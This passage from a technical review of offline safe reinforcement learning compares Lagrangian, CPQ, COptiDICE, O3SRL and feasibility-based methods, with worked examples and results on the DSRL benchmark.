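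The search for a good policy also favours cost estimates that are too low. Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true cost of 25, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4.5. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 18 on average, so if the limit is d = 20, that policy looks safe even though its true cost is above the limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such errors do more harm in the cost than in the reward. If the reward critic's estimate is 10 too high for every policy, the best policy still ranks first. The cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed threshold. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had already made this point in *COptiDICE*, noting that improving a policy may need only the relative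 order of the reward values, while a constraint depends on the cost value itself.

In the example, the multiplier update lowers λ by 2η when it should raise it by 5η. If the critic underestimates every policy's cost by the same 7 units, an estimated cost of at most 20 means a true cost of at most 27, so the algorithm correctly solves the constrained problem for the wrong limit. In the three-speed example from the section on linear programming, the agent would choose medium 67.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. The correct multiplier is 0.1 at both limits, so inspecting λ would not reveal the error.

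Overestimating costs makes the policy too cautious, and the same error matters more when the limit is strict. If the critic overestimates every cost by 7, a limit of 20 acts as a limit of 13 on the true cost. A limit of 5 becomes impossible to meet, because true costs cannot be negative, and λ grows for as long as training continues.

The argument is exact only if the error is the same for every policy. Real critics make different errors for different actions, and overrating the reward of one unusual action changes the ranking. If the reward estimates are wrong by at most e, the chosen policy can earn up to 2e less than the best one. If the cost estimates are wrong by at most e, the policy can exceed the limit by up to e, which breaks the safety requirement.

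### A game between two learners

Le and colleagues present their algorithm as the first for learning a policy from logged data under several constraints. It searches over random mixtures of policies and, like some of the convergence proofs, treats the Lagrangian as a game between a policy learner and a multiplier learner. With one constraint, each round has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current λ. The algorithm uses fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly trains a network to predict r − λc + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) for every record in the log. The policy takes the action with the highest prediction.
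2. Estimate that policy's reward and cost. For the cost, a second procedure trains a network to predict c + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), so it uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one. Le and colleagues introduced this method, fitted Q evaluation, which later work has often used by itself.
3. Average all the policies and multipliers so far, and check whether either learner could still gain much by changing its choice. If neither could gain more than a small amount ω in total, return the mixture of policies.
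4. Otherwise, update λ.

The threshold enters the check in step 3, which evaluates the Lagrangian, and the update in step 4:

λ ← Bλe^{ηz} / (λe^{ηz} + B − λ), with z = Ĵ_c − d.

Here Ĵ_c is the estimated cost of the latest policy, and B is a cap on λ. The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which must be a slip, since it would lower λ when the constraint is violated and the multiplier learner is supposed to penalise violations. With B = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 5, a correct cost estimate of 25 against a limit of 20 raises λ to 6.2, while the mistaken estimate of 18 lowers it to 4.5.

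The cap B determines how far the final mixture may exceed the limit, even with perfect estimates. When the algorithm stops, the definition of the gap implies that

violation ≤ (J_r − V* + ω) / B,

where J_r is the mixture's reward and V* is the best reward within the limit. If an unsafe policy can earn at most 9 more than V* and ω is 1, a cap of 10 allows a violation of 1. Doubling B halves this bound. But the number of rounds in the paper's convergence theorem grows with B², and each round trains two policies and estimates the reward and cost of each.

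The paper also gives a bound that includes estimation errors, but its constraint part is too loose to be useful. As printed, that part contains a term that stays above twice the largest single-step cost, however large B is. In one of the paper's experiments, where an episode's cost is at most 1 and the limit is 0.1, any policy would satisfy the bound.

The theory for fitted Q evaluation shows how much the accuracy of the estimated cost depends on the log. With γ = 0.99, a regression error of ε can become an error of about 1,000ε√β in the estimated cost, where β measures how much more often a state and action could occur together under some policy than they do in the log. If the log contains each of ten actions equally often in every state, and no policy visits any state more than ten times as often as it occurs in the log, β is at most 100 and the regression error can be multiplied by about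 10,000.

β can also be enormous. Le and colleagues give the example of a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions succeeds and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with its length. If the lock needs 20 correct choices between two buttons, random logging opens it about once in a million attempts.

The first experiment used Frozen Lake, a game where an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice. The log contained 5,000 runs of a policy that sometimes took random wrong turns. Le and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to falling into a hole and set d = 0.1, about three-quarters of the logging policy's cost. The learned policy stayed within the limit and did about as well at reaching the goal as an online agent trained without the constraint. This is an easy case for a constraint, though, because a fall ends the run, so the agent has to avoid holes to reach the goal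 anyway.

In the second, harder experiment, a simulated racing car had to cover the track quickly with limits on braking and on its distance from the centre of the lane, using only camera images and 12 actions. The log had about 94,000 steps from an online agent, and Le and colleagues set each limit at 75 per cent of that agent's level. The mixture broke the braking limit in several early rounds, but then met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained agent. An older offline method that used the same multipliers as fixed penalties also drove well but did not meet the constraints acceptably.

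The mixture can be awkward to deploy, and Le and colleagues suggest using the cost and reward estimates to select a single policy from it. The result then depends even more on those estimates, and a single policy may not match the mixture's combination of reward and cost.

### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

Fitted Q iteration evaluates every possible action in the next state, including those missing from the log. Offline algorithms developed around 2019 instead keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. BCQ trains a model to imitate the logged actions, samples actions from it, and allows only small changes to them. BEAR limits a statistical distance between the new policy and the logged one.

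Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to each, and used the results, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, as baselines for their own algorithm. In general form, these methods

maximise the average of Q_r(s, a) over logged states

subject to the average of Q_c(s, a) ≤ d and D(π, π_β) ≤ ξ,

where π_β is the logging policy, D measures the distance between the two policies, and ξ is the permitted distance. Each training round updates both critics from the log, improves the policy with the current multipliers, and then adjusts the multipliers. The threshold enters only the cost multiplier's update, through the difference between estimated cost and d.

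Later implementations use the PID rule for this update. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) bases its versions of both algorithms on the multiplier in FSRL, a software library that takes the cost limit as a parameter when the designer sets up the policy. But a PID rule cannot correct a wrong estimate. If the critic keeps predicting a cost of 18 against a limit of 20, the penalty eventually disappears, even though the policy's true cost is 25.

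Xu and colleagues also point out that, even with a perfect cost critic, the two constraints can conflict if the log contains unsafe behaviour. Suppose there is a single decision, and the log is split evenly between an action with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 50. Copying the log costs 30 on average. To meet a limit of 20, the policy has to choose the lower-cost action at least 75 per cent of the time. That puts it 0.13 away from the log by a common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the designer allows a distance of only 0.05, the lowest-cost permitted policy still costs about 23.7. No policy satisfies both constraints, so both multipliers keep rising, and the reward has less and less influence on what the policy learns.

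Deleting the unsafe episodes and training on the rest may discard the most rewarding parts of the log, such as a fast, harmless stretch of driving before a collision. A good offline learner should be able to combine that stretch with careful driving from another episode.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on three simulated robots, BEAR-Lag's two multipliers rose alternately and outweighed the reward, as expected from this argument. BCQ-Lag did better, but its performance rose and fell repeatedly during training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a similar conflict, although BCQ stays close to the logged data by restricting the candidate actions and so doesn't need a second multiplier for distance.

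### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' own algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), gives a high predicted cost to actions unlike those in the log, then excludes every action whose predicted cost is above the cost limit. It does not explicitly limit how far the policy can move from the logged data.

To recognise unfamiliar actions, CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each logged action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. The codes of familiar actions tend to follow a standard bell curve. If the policy proposes an action whose code departs too far from this curve, CPQ classifies the action as unfamiliar. CPQ then repeats three updates.

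The first trains the cost critic to minimise

(prediction error on logged steps)² − α × (average Q_c of unfamiliar actions).

The second term raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, and α grows until the average predicted cost of these actions reaches 1.5d. So α is also a Lagrange multiplier, but it enforces a minimum on this average instead of a maximum on the policy's cost.

The second update trains the reward critic towards

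r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d] · Q_r(s′, a′),

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 if it is false. An unsafe next action therefore contributes no future reward. The third update trains the policy to maximise the average of

1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ d] · Q_r(s, a).

The threshold d thus appears in all three updates. The table gives an example with d = 20.

| Action | In the log | Q_r | Q_c | Score for the policy |
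|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Fast | Yes | 12 | 35 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | No | 15 | 10, raised to 30 | 0 |

The adjustment makes the policy choose the careful action, because without it the unfamiliar action would look both safest and most rewarding. A designer cannot simply raise the limit to 40 in the trained critics, since the unfamiliar action's predicted cost in the table is only 30 and would pass the test. The designer would have to retrain CPQ with d = 40, which would push that cost up to 60.

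CPQ does not use a multiplier to weigh reward against cost. Xu and colleagues tried one in preliminary experiments, but it worked poorly, probably because raising the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions also distorts predictions for similar familiar ones. They train two reward critics and use the lower prediction, which protects against overestimating reward. They use only one cost critic, because taking the lower of two predictions would underestimate cost.

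CPQ replaces the multiplier with a yes-or-no test, which changes the problem. A CMDP limits the average cost from the start of the episode, while CPQ tests the future cost of each action in each state. In the three-speed example with d = 20, medium has a cost of 40 and fails the test, so CPQ always chooses slow and earns 4, while the optimal mix earns 6. The test also relies on the paper's assumption that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an unsafe action with a score of 0 could look best.

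The test is only as accurate as the cost critic. If the critic estimates a cost of 18 for a logged action whose true cost is 25, the action passes and its reward counts in full. Xu and colleagues prove that CPQ's cost estimate eventually stays within d in every logged state. In their idealised analysis the estimate is never below the true cost, so the true cost stays within d too, but a critic trained on a finite log can underestimate. Their bound on the lost reward is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the square root of the critics' error by at least 400,000.

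The experiments used three walking or running robots, with motor torque as the cost and a limit of 30 on its discounted sum. Each log had two million steps, half from a safe policy that CPO had trained with the same limit and half from an unsafe policy with a higher reward. CPQ met the limit and got a higher reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Le and colleagues' method, which Xu and colleagues had to adapt for continuous actions, diverged on all three robots because of errors on out-of-distribution actions. CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit because it occasionally classified an in-distribution action as out-of-distribution.

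These results probably overstate how well CPQ works as a safety method. Torque gives the critic a cost to learn from at every step, whereas real logs may contain very few accidents. Also, half of the data came from a policy already trained to meet the limit.

Xu and colleagues also varied the limit and report that CPQ adapted well. They describe this as adjusting the limit after the fact, meaning that a new limit requires no new data, although CPQ must still be retrained.

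### COptiDICE: correcting the frequencies in the log

COptiDICE returns to occupancy measures, which count how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Instead of asking critics about unfamiliar actions, it gives every record in the log a weight, so that the weighted log resembles the experience of the best policy. Lee and colleagues scale the occupancy measure x to add up to 1. The cost return is then an average cost per step, and d is a rate, such as 0.02 for 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. The objective is

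maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) − α D(x, x_D)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d and the usual flow constraints.

Here x_D contains the frequencies in the log, D measures how far x departs from them, and α sets the penalty for departing. With α = 0, this is the ordinary linear programme for a CMDP.

The algorithm computes the correction w(s, a) = x(s, a)/x_D(s, a) rather than computing x directly. If an action makes up 2 per cent of the log and the best policy would take it in 6 per cent of its steps, w is 3. An action that never appears in the log gets no weight, so the method cannot choose it on the basis of an optimistic guess.

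As in the dual of the linear programme, there is a multiplier λ for cost and a number v(s) for each state. Together they give every record an advantage,

e = r − λc + γv(s′) − v(s).

The best correction then follows from a formula. If D is the average of ½(w − 1)² over the log, it is

w = max(0, 1 + e/α).

With α = 2, a record with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with an advantage of −3 gets 0. Only v and λ remain unknown, and Lee and colleagues show that both can be found by minimising a single convex function. Methods with critics instead train the critics, the policy and the multiplier towards three different objectives, which can be unstable.

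This benefit is smaller in practice. Once neural networks represent v and the policy, the problem is no longer convex in the parameters. The algorithm must also estimate each advantage from one observed next state, which biases the result when the environment is random. Lee and colleagues show that the practical objective equals the function they want to minimise when the environment is deterministic, and is otherwise an upper bound on it.

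In the simplest version, the estimated cost is the average of w × c over the log, and a gradient step for the multiplier is

λ ← [λ + η(average of wc − d)]₊.

Policies trained with this version often exceeded the cost limit when Lee and colleagues deployed them, because the weighted average is still an estimate from a finite log. COptiDICE therefore replaces the estimate with an upper bound. To compute the bound, it finds the weights on the records that maximise the policy's estimated cost. These weights must stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original ones and still approximately describe a policy's flow from state to state. The calculation adds two unknowns, a number τ and a function χ(s), which the algorithm trains with the others.

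Suppose the log suggests a rate of 18 unsafe steps in 1,000, while the true rate is 25 and the limit is 20. If all the corrections are 1 and we leave out the flow condition, setting ε = 0.0012 allows new weights that raise the estimate to about 25. The upper bound U now exceeds the limit, and the final update,

λ ← [λ + η(U − d)]₊,

raises λ instead of lowering it. This protection has a price when the original estimate is accurate. With the same ε, the estimated rate would have to fall to about 14 before the upper bound met the limit of 20, leaving almost a third of the allowance unused.

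The designer must choose ε. An earlier method, CoinDICE, links ε to the number of records, which gives a valid confidence bound when the log is large enough. COptiDICE simplifies the calculation by treating the corrections w as known and ε as an adjustable setting, so its upper bound is a cautious estimate rather than a guarantee.

The last step turns the weights into a policy. When there are few states, the algorithm divides the weighted frequencies, as in linear programming. For robots, it trains a network to imitate the logged actions, weighting each action by w.

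### How the log affects COptiDICE

Lee and colleagues first tested COptiDICE on small, randomly generated CMDPs, 10,000 for each setting, with a cost limit of 0.1. They varied the size of the log from 10 to 2,000 episodes. One comparison method estimated the transition probabilities from the log and solved the resulting linear programme. With few episodes, it badly exceeded the limit because it relied on states and actions for which it had almost no data. Staying close to the log helped when the logging policy had a cost of 0.09, just within the limit, but drew the learned policies towards unsafe behaviour when that cost was 0.11. In the latter case, only COptiDICE with the upper bound generally met the limit, and with very small logs it gave up some reward to do so.

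The COptiDICE experiments then used simulated robots from the Real-World RL suite, where a cost of 1 marks each step that breaks a safety rule. Because there were no established offline methods for continuous actions with constraints, the researchers built one by adding a cost critic and a multiplier to an existing offline algorithm, as in BCQ-Lag. In logs where 80 per cent of episodes met the limit, this method had a lower cost than plain imitation on three robots but also a clearly lower reward. COptiDICE without the upper bound often broke the limit. The full version broke it less often and got a much higher reward than imitation.

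Lee and colleagues repeated the walking-robot test with logs in which only 50 or 20 per cent of the episodes met the limit. Both reward and cost rose for every method as the share of unsafe episodes grew, but the upper bound still made COptiDICE less likely to break the limit. They produced these logs by training online agents at several thresholds and saving policies along the way, so the logs covered a wide range of reward and cost. The records of a single hospital or delivery company might not cover such a wide range.

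## How the one-threshold offline methods fare in tests, 2023 to 2026

Le, Xu, Lee and their colleagues each chose their own tasks and logs, so their results are hard to compare. In 2023 Liu and colleagues provided a common test, DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They ran their own implementations of BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on it.

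### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 simulated tasks and more than 75,000 logged episodes. Twenty-one tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots do things such as pressing buttons, pushing boxes or running under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle in shorter episodes. The other nine use MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with three difficulty levels and three traffic densities.

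Liu and colleagues produced the logs by training online agents at a range of thresholds with several algorithms, including CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. They plotted every episode by its total cost and total reward, then removed episodes from the crowded parts of the plot. The remaining logs cover behaviour from cautious to reckless.

Each trained policy receives a normalised cost, which is safe at 1 or below, and a normalised reward,

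(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the policy's reward return and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. A policy that earns less than R_min has a negative score.

Liu and colleagues test every method at three thresholds per task. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the values as 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE need retraining from scratch for each threshold. With three training runs per threshold, the full benchmark takes 342 runs per method. Each run has 20 test episodes, so each published score averages 180 episodes.

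Averaging over thresholds can hide a failure at the strictest one. Suppose a method produces a policy with a cost of 17 whatever the threshold. At thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43, which average 0.99. The method would count as safe on that task, even though its cost exceeds the threshold of 10 by 70 per cent.

### Scores on the 38 tasks

The table below counts the tasks on which each method is safe in the results that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. The third column counts only those on which the method also has a normalised reward of at least 0.2. That cut-off is arbitrary, but it removes policies that do almost nothing. The last row shows BC-Safe, a simple baseline that imitates only the logged episodes that meet the limit.

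| Method | Safe tasks, of 38 | Safe, with reward of at least 0.2 | Average normalised cost: Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 8 (21%) | 8 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 (37%) | 2 | 2.70 | 3.80 | 0.39 |
| CPQ | 20 (53%) | 6 | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 8 (21%) | 6 | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.77 |
| BC-Safe | 31 (82%) | 18 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

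Plain imitation of safe episodes is safe on more tasks than any of the four methods. CPQ comes closest, but its 20 safe tasks include all nine in MetaDrive, where its reward is always negative. On CarButton2, where a small car has to press buttons among obstacles, CPQ's cost is 12.5 times the limit. Its yes-or-no test of whether an action's predicted cost is within the limit may explain both results. If the cost critic puts every action above the limit, the policy has no reward left to maximise, and if the critic puts dangerous actions below the limit, the test doesn't discourage them. On HalfCheetah, BCQ-Lag earns the highest reward of any method, but at 18 times the permitted cost.

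Liu and colleagues attribute these swings mainly to errors in estimated cost, but the design of the task matters too. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both include a task in which a car drives in circles within a safe region, with nearly identical definitions. CPQ earns a reward of 0.71 at a normalised cost of 0.33 on the Bullet version, but only 0.02 at a cost of 2.29 on the easier Safety-Gymnasium version. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes make the task harder to learn.

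They also tested the methods on altered logs. Most methods had lower costs with more data, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount. Next, they deleted the most rewarding of the low-cost episodes, so that high reward appeared in the log mostly alongside high cost. On the Bullet tasks, the resulting policies usually had both high reward and high cost. Finally, they relabelled up to 10 per cent of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, to imitate lucky or faulty records. CPQ lost much of its reward on Safety-Gymnasium and its cost rose.

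### What simulated logs cannot show

Liu and colleagues tuned each method by running its trained policies in the simulator, because they wanted to measure each method at its best. They began with no cost limit, then adjusted the safety settings at a limit of 40. They note that tuning without such trials is an open problem. A hospital cannot try several penalty settings on patients before choosing one, so the same methods would probably do worse there.

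The simulated logs are also unusually informative. They record every unsafe step as a cost, whereas a real log may omit near misses, or people may have to decide afterwards what counted as harm. The episodes come from agents trained at many thresholds, so a log usually contains good behaviour near the limit under test. The policy then acts in the same simulator that produced its data, so it doesn't face the changes of season, staff or equipment that can occur in real use.

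Small tests are a poor way to measure rare accidents. If an accident happens in one episode in a thousand, there is about an 84 per cent chance that it won't happen in any of the 180 test episodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three simulators are a narrow basis and ask other researchers to contribute real-world datasets.

### Strict limits

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests several methods on the eight Bullet tasks at a limit of 5. Even BC-Safe, which learns by imitation, is safe on only one of them. BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE are also safe on one each, and CPQ is safe on five.

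A strict limit is hard to meet partly because the log contains few episodes that meet it and many that get more reward by breaking it. Errors in the cost critic also matter more when the limit is strict. The published scores for COptiDICE also suggest that its policies hardly respond to the limit.

A policy with the same cost C at limits of 10, 20 and 40 has an average normalised cost of C(1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40)/3, or about 0.058C. Dividing COptiDICE's normalised costs in DSRL by 0.058 therefore gives the cost per episode it would have had if it ignored the limit. The next table compares this with its measured cost per episode at a limit of 5.

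| Task | Cost implied by the DSRL average | Cost at a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0 | 0 |
| AntRun | 16 | 16 |
| DroneCircle | 17 | 18 |
| BallCircle | 45 | 47 |
| CarCircle | 54 | 54 |
| BallRun | 60 | 54 |
| DroneRun | 71 | 75 |
| AntCircle | 86 | 87 |

The two columns come from different experiments with the same published code, and their values are close. COptiDICE's rewards are also almost the same in both. Retraining COptiDICE for a stricter limit therefore seems to have produced much the same policy in these tests.

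### O3SRL: choosing from a list of multipliers

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method, O3SRL, for limits this strict. Like Le and colleagues' algorithm, it treats the Lagrangian as a game between a policy learner and a multiplier learner. Le and colleagues have to estimate the cost of every new policy from the log before they can update λ, which is slow and lets errors accumulate. O3SRL instead gives the multiplier learner a short list of K candidate values. Each round has four steps:

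1. Draw a candidate λ at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Give every logged record a new reward, r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d).
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on these new rewards.
4. Estimate the policy's return V under r′. Multiply the probability p of the chosen candidate by exp(−ηV/p), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

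The term (1 − γ)d adds up to d over a long discounted episode, so V estimates the Lagrangian. The multiplier learner is meant to keep the Lagrangian low, so a candidate that leads to a high V becomes less likely. Dividing by p gives more weight to candidates the algorithm seldom tries. This update rule, called EXP3, comes from research on the problem of a gambler who must choose between slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played.

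The outcome depends on which candidates are on the list. In the three-speed example with d = 20, suppose the policy has time to reach its best response in every round. If the candidates are 0 and 0.2, V is 10 for the first and 8 for the second, so EXP3 settles on 0.2 and the agent always drives slowly, at a cost of 0. If 0.05 is added to the list, its V is 7, the lowest of the three, so EXP3 settles on it instead and the agent drives at medium speed, at a cost of 40.

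For the theoretical version, the paper proves that the average policy and the average multiplier come within a certain error of a saddle point. Ignoring constants, that error is

ε(n) + √(K/T) + 1/K,

where ε(n) is the error of the offline learner with n records and T is the number of rounds. A longer list contains a value closer to the best multiplier but takes longer to explore. For 100,000 rounds, the formula favours about 74 candidates. The experiments used 5, and increasing the number to 10 brought little improvement.

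The theorem assumes that the estimate of V is correct on average. An offline learner never observes its policy's return, so getting such an estimate is much of the original difficulty. The list of multipliers must also extend high enough to include the best one. The paper's argument for a bounded list is that, whenever the best multiplier is positive, a multiplier of 1 solves the dual problem equally well. This is wrong, because the best multiplier in the three-speed example is 0.1, and it would be 10 if all the rewards were 100 times larger. The search range in the experiments is 0 to 5, which would exclude 10.

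The version in the experiments departs further from the theorem, making only ten small policy updates in each round and deploying the final policy instead of the average. Even so, O3SRL was the only method tested that kept its average cost within the limit of 5 on all eight tasks. Its reward was 0.62 on BallCircle, at a normalised cost of 0.06, and 0.66 on CarCircle, at 0.11. CPQ did better on CarCircle, with a reward of 0.71 and no cost.

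One of these safe results is an average that includes an unsafe policy. On DroneRun, O3SRL's normalised cost over three training runs has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had a cost near 0 and the third about twice the permitted cost. A designer who trained the method only once could have deployed that third policy.

O3SRL achieved higher rewards at looser cost limits. On DroneCircle, its reward rose from 0.49 at a limit of 5 to 0.53 at 20 and 0.65 at 40. On DroneRun, its reward rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and at a limit of 40 the policy incurred less than half the permitted cost. Each limit required a new training run, as with the older methods.

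### Combining conflicting gradients

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, keep a multiplier but rely on it less. Their method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the logged actions. A diffusion model is a network that generates samples by removing noise step by step. It can represent complicated behaviour but is slow to run, so DRCORL trains a simpler policy for deployment and uses the diffusion model only to keep that policy close to the logged actions.

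DRCORL improves the policy by computing one gradient for reward and another for the penalised objective, which subtracts λ times the cost. If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, it averages them. Otherwise it first removes the part of each that opposes the other. Suppose the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the penalised one is (−1, 1). Removing the opposing parts gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both objectives for a small enough step.

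Guo and colleagues report that DRCORL consistently met its cost limits on DSRL with the same settings across tasks. Their theoretical guarantees are weaker. One result bounds the new policy's cost by the logging policy's cost plus a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². Like the similar bound for CPO, this bound can exceed the highest cost any policy could incur. It also can't show that the new policy's cost stays within d if the logging policy was unsafe. A separate convergence theorem applies to small tables of states and actions, covers a weighted mixture of policies, and leaves out the diffusion term.

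### How much data the theory requires

Whether any offline method can succeed depends on coverage, meaning how well the log represents the states and actions that matter. Older theorems often assume full coverage, in which the log contains every state and action that any policy might visit. Partial coverage is a weaker assumption. In its usual form, it requires only that the log cover the best policy, with a coefficient

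C* = the largest value of x*(s, a) / x_D(s, a).

Here x* is the occupancy measure of the best policy within the limit and x_D contains the frequencies in the log, each scaled to add up to 1. If the best policy takes an action the log never contains, C* is infinite. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) used this coefficient to prove a lower bound on the number of records any algorithm needs for an offline CMDP.

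Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Efficient*, give a primal-dual algorithm that needs only partial coverage. It applies to convex CMDPs, a broader class in which the objective and the constraints may be curved functions of the occupancy measure. A designer could, for example, penalise the squared distance between the policy's visits and a desired pattern. The algorithm starts from the linear programme for occupancy measures and adds parameters for uncertainty. With n records, its error is of order

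1 / ((1 − γ)√n).

Halving the error takes four times as many records. The previous best bound was larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so if the constants are equal, the new bound gives the same guarantee with 1/10,000 as many records.

Partial coverage is still hard to verify. Calculating C* requires knowing the best policy, which the designer is trying to find. The best policy also changes with the threshold, so a log can cover it very well for a limit of 40 and not at all for a limit of 5. More records from the same drivers or doctors do not help if they never behave as the stricter limit requires.

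The computation can be out of reach too. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) analyses a primal-dual algorithm that returns a random choice among all the policies from training. One of its conditions on the number of rounds T is

2(C*)²/√T + (1 + 1/φ + 2/(1 − γ)) / (2√T) ≤ ε,

where φ is the Slater margin and ε is the target error. With C* = 10, φ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T has to be about 930 million. The guarantee would then cover a mixture of 930 million policies, but not the last one. Practical methods such as O3SRL deploy a single neural network after a far shorter run, so bounds of this kind do not explain their scores.

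### States from which safety is still possible

FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the multiplier and instead checks whether each state is feasible, meaning that some policy can keep every later step safe. When the delivery van approaches a cyclist, its state is feasible at 30 metres because it can still brake in time. At 3 metres and the same speed, it is too late to brake, so the state is infeasible even though the van has not yet incurred any cost.

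Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, describe how FISOR learns this distinction from a log and build their own method, FOCAL, on the same idea. Both set h(s) = −1 in a state with no cost and h(s) = 25 in a state with a cost. The hazard of a state is then

V_h(s) = the smallest value, over all policies, of the largest h on the way from s.

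A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. A hazard critic learns from each record by moving its prediction towards

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

With γ = 0.99, a state that is harmless in itself but inevitably leads to a collision at the next step receives a value of about 24.7. States that make a collision unavoidable therefore count as dangerous too. The algorithm searches only the logged actions for the least hazardous behaviour, so that it does not have to evaluate actions missing from the data.

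The policy then pursues reward in feasible states and tries to reduce the violation in infeasible ones. FISOR trains a diffusion model to do this, giving each logged action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage. Errors in the critic can therefore have a large effect. At a temperature of 1, overestimating an advantage by 2 multiplies the action's weight by 7.4. Practical versions cap the weights to prevent extreme values, but this gives the best actions the same weight.

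FOCAL replaces the weights with small adjustments to the logged actions. Whereas CPQ uses a variational autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar actions, FOCAL trains this kind of network to reproduce each logged action with a slight change. In feasible states, the change follows the gradient that raises predicted reward, and in infeasible states it follows the gradient that lowers hazard. At deployment, the network generates several candidate actions, varying them less when the state is close to danger. FOCAL discards any that its hazard critic rates as unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the least hazardous candidate.

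Keswani and colleagues compared these methods on 26 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. The table lists average normalised reward, then average normalised cost.

| Method | Safe tasks, of 26 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
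| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

CPQ earned a reward of zero or less on all 12 of its safe tasks, so FISOR and FOCAL are far ahead at strict limits. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR, taking 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps on the two-legged Walker2d robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

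The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* also ran FISOR at a limit of 5 and found it unsafe on BallRun and DroneRun, with normalised costs of 1.28 and 2.52. Keswani and colleagues report 0.00 and 0.55 for the same tasks. Many of their standard deviations for CPQ and BCQ-Lag also match those in the original DSRL results to two decimal places, even where the averages differ fourfold, so the matching standard deviations probably do not describe the new runs.

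Unlike a CMDP, feasibility-based methods also make no use of the threshold d in training, so they cannot accept some cost for more reward even when the designer allows it. In the three-speed example, slow is the only choice that avoids all cost, so a perfect feasibility-based agent would earn 4 at every limit, while the best constrained policy earns 6 at d = 20 and 8 at d = 40. Giving up that reward makes sense if the cost stands for hitting a cyclist, but not if it stands for tyre wear.

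DSRL evaluates every method by its average cost per episode, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not test the stricter goal either. On Walker2d, with a cost limit of 10, FISOR had a normalised cost of 0.97, or about 9.7 per episode. It therefore counted as safe, although it aims for zero cost.

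## Why the threshold is fixed before training, and what that costs

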